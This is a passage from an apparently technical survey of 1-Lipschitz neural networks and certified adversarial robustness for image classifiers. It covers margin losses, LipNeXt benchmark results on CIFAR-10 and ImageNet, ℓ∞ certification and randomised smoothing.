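Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that ReLU networks built from the residual layer above can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, this time in the ℓ2 norm. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), the layer sends (x₁, x₂) to their maximum and minimum, as MaxMin does. Any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, so a chain of these layers can compute it exactly by comparing two numbers at a time.

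The theorem's construction first computes all the linear pieces side by side. If n pieces have nearly parallel gradients of length 1, the matrix that computes them has norm close to √n, even though the final maximum has Lipschitz constant 1. In practice, developers limit the norm of this matrix to 1, and the theorem does not cover networks with that limit. A second construction by Murari and colleagues has explicit limits on every layer and needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, but it may need many layers. For networks with several outputs, such as classifiers, they show that similar networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves.

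### Losses that enlarge margins

A 1-Lipschitz network's certificates are useless if its margins are close to zero, but its margins can't be large everywhere. The difference between two class scores changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so if two training images of different classes lie a distance D apart, their margins add up to at most √2 D. Enlarging one margin may therefore shrink another.

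The usual training loss, cross-entropy, applies softmax to the scores and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Rescaling the scores changes this loss but not the certified radius. With two classes, a margin of 0.34 gives the correct class a probability of only 58%, so training continues to enlarge the margin. If we multiply the scores by 32, the probability is 99.998%, and training is driven mainly by images that the network still gets wrong. A larger scale therefore favours accuracy over large certified radii.

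In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) choose the scale automatically. After each pass through the data, they find the factor to divide the scores by so that the predicted probabilities match the accuracy on held-out images. They then divide the allowed Lipschitz constant by that factor. In one experiment, the constant that gave the best match was about 32, and a network trained with a constant of 1 was much less accurate. Rescaling that network's scores after training could correct its probabilities but not its predictions.

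Other losses include the target radius ε directly. GloRo, a training method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an artificial class whose score is √2 Lε plus the highest score among the classes other than the predicted one. The network certifies a prediction at radius ε exactly when the artificial class does not have the highest score. Suppose the scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, and L = 1. The artificial score is 0.88 for ε = 0.2, so the prediction is certified at that radius, but it rises to 1.02 for ε = 0.3, so the prediction is not certified there. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged list of classes then trains the network for accuracy and certification together.

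EMMA, from 2023, instead raises the scores of the wrong classes before computing the cross-entropy. It adjusts the increases for each image so that training concentrates on the wrong classes that score close to the correct one. Lai and colleagues designed their logit annealing loss to account for a network's limited capacity to give images large margins. An earlier loss rewarded every increase in margin, and they found that this reward could dominate the gradient. Their loss reduces the reward once an image's margin comfortably exceeds the target, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

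### Certified scores

LipNeXt appears to have the highest published certified scores for networks of this kind. Hu and colleagues designed it to avoid convolutions, since a single-channel convolution that preserves the length of every vector can only shift the signal or flip its sign if the kernel is short compared with the signal. Let a and b be the first and last non-zero entries of a one-dimensional kernel, d positions apart. A copy of the kernel shifted by d positions overlaps the original in one entry, so their inner product is ab, which is not zero. But the columns of an orthogonal matrix are perpendicular, so d must be zero and the kernel has only one non-zero entry. Hu and colleagues state this result for kernels of any size, but it fails when the kernel has as many entries as the signal. The kernel (−½, ½, ½, ½), for instance, preserves the length of every signal of four values that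 wraps around.

LipNeXt mixes the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and then reverses the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. At the end, the network computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions. By the reverse triangle inequality, this step also has Lipschitz constant 1. Removing the shifts reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine neighbouring pixels.

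The table gives accuracy and certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii, as reported by Hu and colleagues. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
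| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one of the image's 3,072 numbers by 36 brightness levels, or all of them by about two thirds of a level each. At the largest radius, AOL and SLL certified more images than either version of LipNeXt trained without extra images, but they were much less accurate on unperturbed images.

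The result in the last row used extra training images generated by a diffusion model. With such images, six kinds of layer, tested in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all scored between 76.4% and 78.3% at the smallest radius, so the choice of layer formula now seems to matter less than the training data.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii, with up to two billion parameters and no generated images.

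| Network | Accuracy, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million, extra images | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt certified only half a percentage point more images than BRONet, which had less than a twentieth of the parameters but was trained on extra images. At radius 1, it certified about eight points more than LiResNet, an earlier residual design. In tests with 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while making a 32-layer network four times as deep added less than a point.

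LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes it practical to train a billion parameters. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the rounding in the whole pipeline. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that accounts for rounding when the network runs. Accounting for rounding lowered certified robust accuracy only slightly on most of the networks tested, but more on those for CIFAR-10.

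### The plain product bound with cosines and sines

Kuang and colleagues leave the weight matrices unconstrained and penalise the product bound during training. They use the activation that replaces each coordinate with its cosine and sine, which preserves the length of very small steps. A trainable scale for each neuron changes the function without changing the bound.

They compared the cosine-sine network on MNIST with four constrained designs (AOL, CPL, SLL and Sandwich) at ten limits on the Lipschitz constant between 10 and 100. Sandwich is a layer built to satisfy the conditions of the semidefinite method LipSDP. They also trained a ReLU network with the same penalty. For four of the limits, the table compares the cosine-sine network's training loss with the lowest loss among the other five networks.

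| Limit | Best other network | Its loss | Cosine-sine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | CPL | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | CPL | 3.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.66 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 27.8 | Sandwich | 4.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | ReLU with the penalty | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine-sine network had the lowest loss at the seven loosest limits, and CPL had the lowest at the three tightest. At a limit of 10, Sandwich and SLL also had lower losses than the cosine-sine network. All the losses were tiny and every network had a test accuracy of about 98% or more, so the differences hardly affected predictions. Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy, and they left sorting activations out of this comparison because sorting ran too slowly.

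The networks differed more clearly in the other experiment, which used autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. With the Lipschitz constant limited to 1 in a norm learned during training, the cosine-sine network's reconstruction error on MNIST was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other constrained networks, this time including those with sorting, were either barely better than principal component analysis or worse than it. This shows that a simple bound can work well when the network suits it, but both experiments used only handwritten digits.

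### Accuracy, data and model size

Constrained networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones. With generated images, LipNeXt reached 63.6% on CIFAR-100, while the ordinary image transformer in the section on attention reached 91.1%, although the two differ in more than the constraint. LipSSD, a 1-Lipschitz network that finds objects in photographs, was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart on one of three datasets. *LipSSD* (2026) reports that training took about twice as long, but running the finished network required no extra computation because the constrained weights fit into standard layers.

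More training data helps, though with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Larger networks need the extra data. In the CIFAR-10 table, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

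Smooth networks may also have to be large, according to a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that Kuang and colleagues cite. The theorem covers networks with p parameters and n training examples, each with d inputs and a label that contains random noise. If a network fits these labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least √(nd/p), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n may be enough to fit them without smoothness.

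CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring the unknown factors, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is about 4 for a network with 10 million parameters and about 1 for one with 154 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem assumes that the data spread out in all d dimensions and that the weights are not extremely large, and real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The theorem gives only a lower limit on the constant needed to fit the training data, so a large network need not be smooth or accurate on new images.

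### Why ℓ∞ is harder

Most of these methods are for ℓ2 perturbations and do not transfer well to ℓ∞. The square matrices that preserve ℓ2 length form a continuous family that an optimiser can move along. The only square matrices that preserve ℓ∞ length rearrange the coordinates and flip some of their signs, so they cannot mix information from different pixels. For a matrix that does mix pixels to have an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the absolute values in each row must sum to at most 1, so each neuron computes at most a weighted average of its inputs, up to signs.

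*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that standard Lipschitz networks cannot achieve the best possible ℓ∞ robustness on some discrete datasets. It proposes using neurons that compute distances, such as ‖x − w‖∞ + b, where w is a list of trainable numbers. By the reverse triangle inequality, such a neuron has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ∞ norm for any w. Two layers of these neurons can represent any function from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output, which shallow GroupSort networks cannot. The paper's SortNet combines distance neurons with GroupSort and achieved better certified robustness than earlier Lipschitz networks.

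An alternative is to convert an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, less than one brightness level, and an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees 4.6/255. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting the ℓ2 certificates of randomised smoothing has nevertheless given state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results.

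### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also produces a Lipschitz function, but it needs no special layers. It runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of the input and counts each output as a vote for a class. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a class's share of the votes gives a score with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise (see the section on certified predictions).

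The bound is tight because a classifier with a flat boundary reaches it. Among all classifiers that give a class the same share at x, a perturbation reduces that share most when the class occupies everything on one side of a flat boundary and the perturbation points straight at the boundary. Moving a distance ε towards the boundary then lowers Φ⁻¹ of the share by exactly ε/σ. For σ = 0.5 and a share of 90%, moving by 0.25 lowers Φ⁻¹ of the share from 1.28 to 0.78. The share falls to 78%, the lowest that a move of this size can produce from 90%.

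In practice, the exact share is unknown. If the network assigns all of 10,000 noisy copies to the same class, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that that class's true share is at least 99.93%. This limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to about 3.8σ, so ten times the computation increases the limit by less than a fifth.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs to certify one image, while a 1-Lipschitz network needs only one. Most smoothing experiments have therefore used at most 1,000 test images. These experiments usually keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%, which Hu and colleagues consider too high where security is critical. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, add that theoretical work suggests smoothing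 certifies smaller radii when inputs have many dimensions.

Newer versions of randomized smoothing need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this method certified predictions almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing and reached higher certified accuracy.
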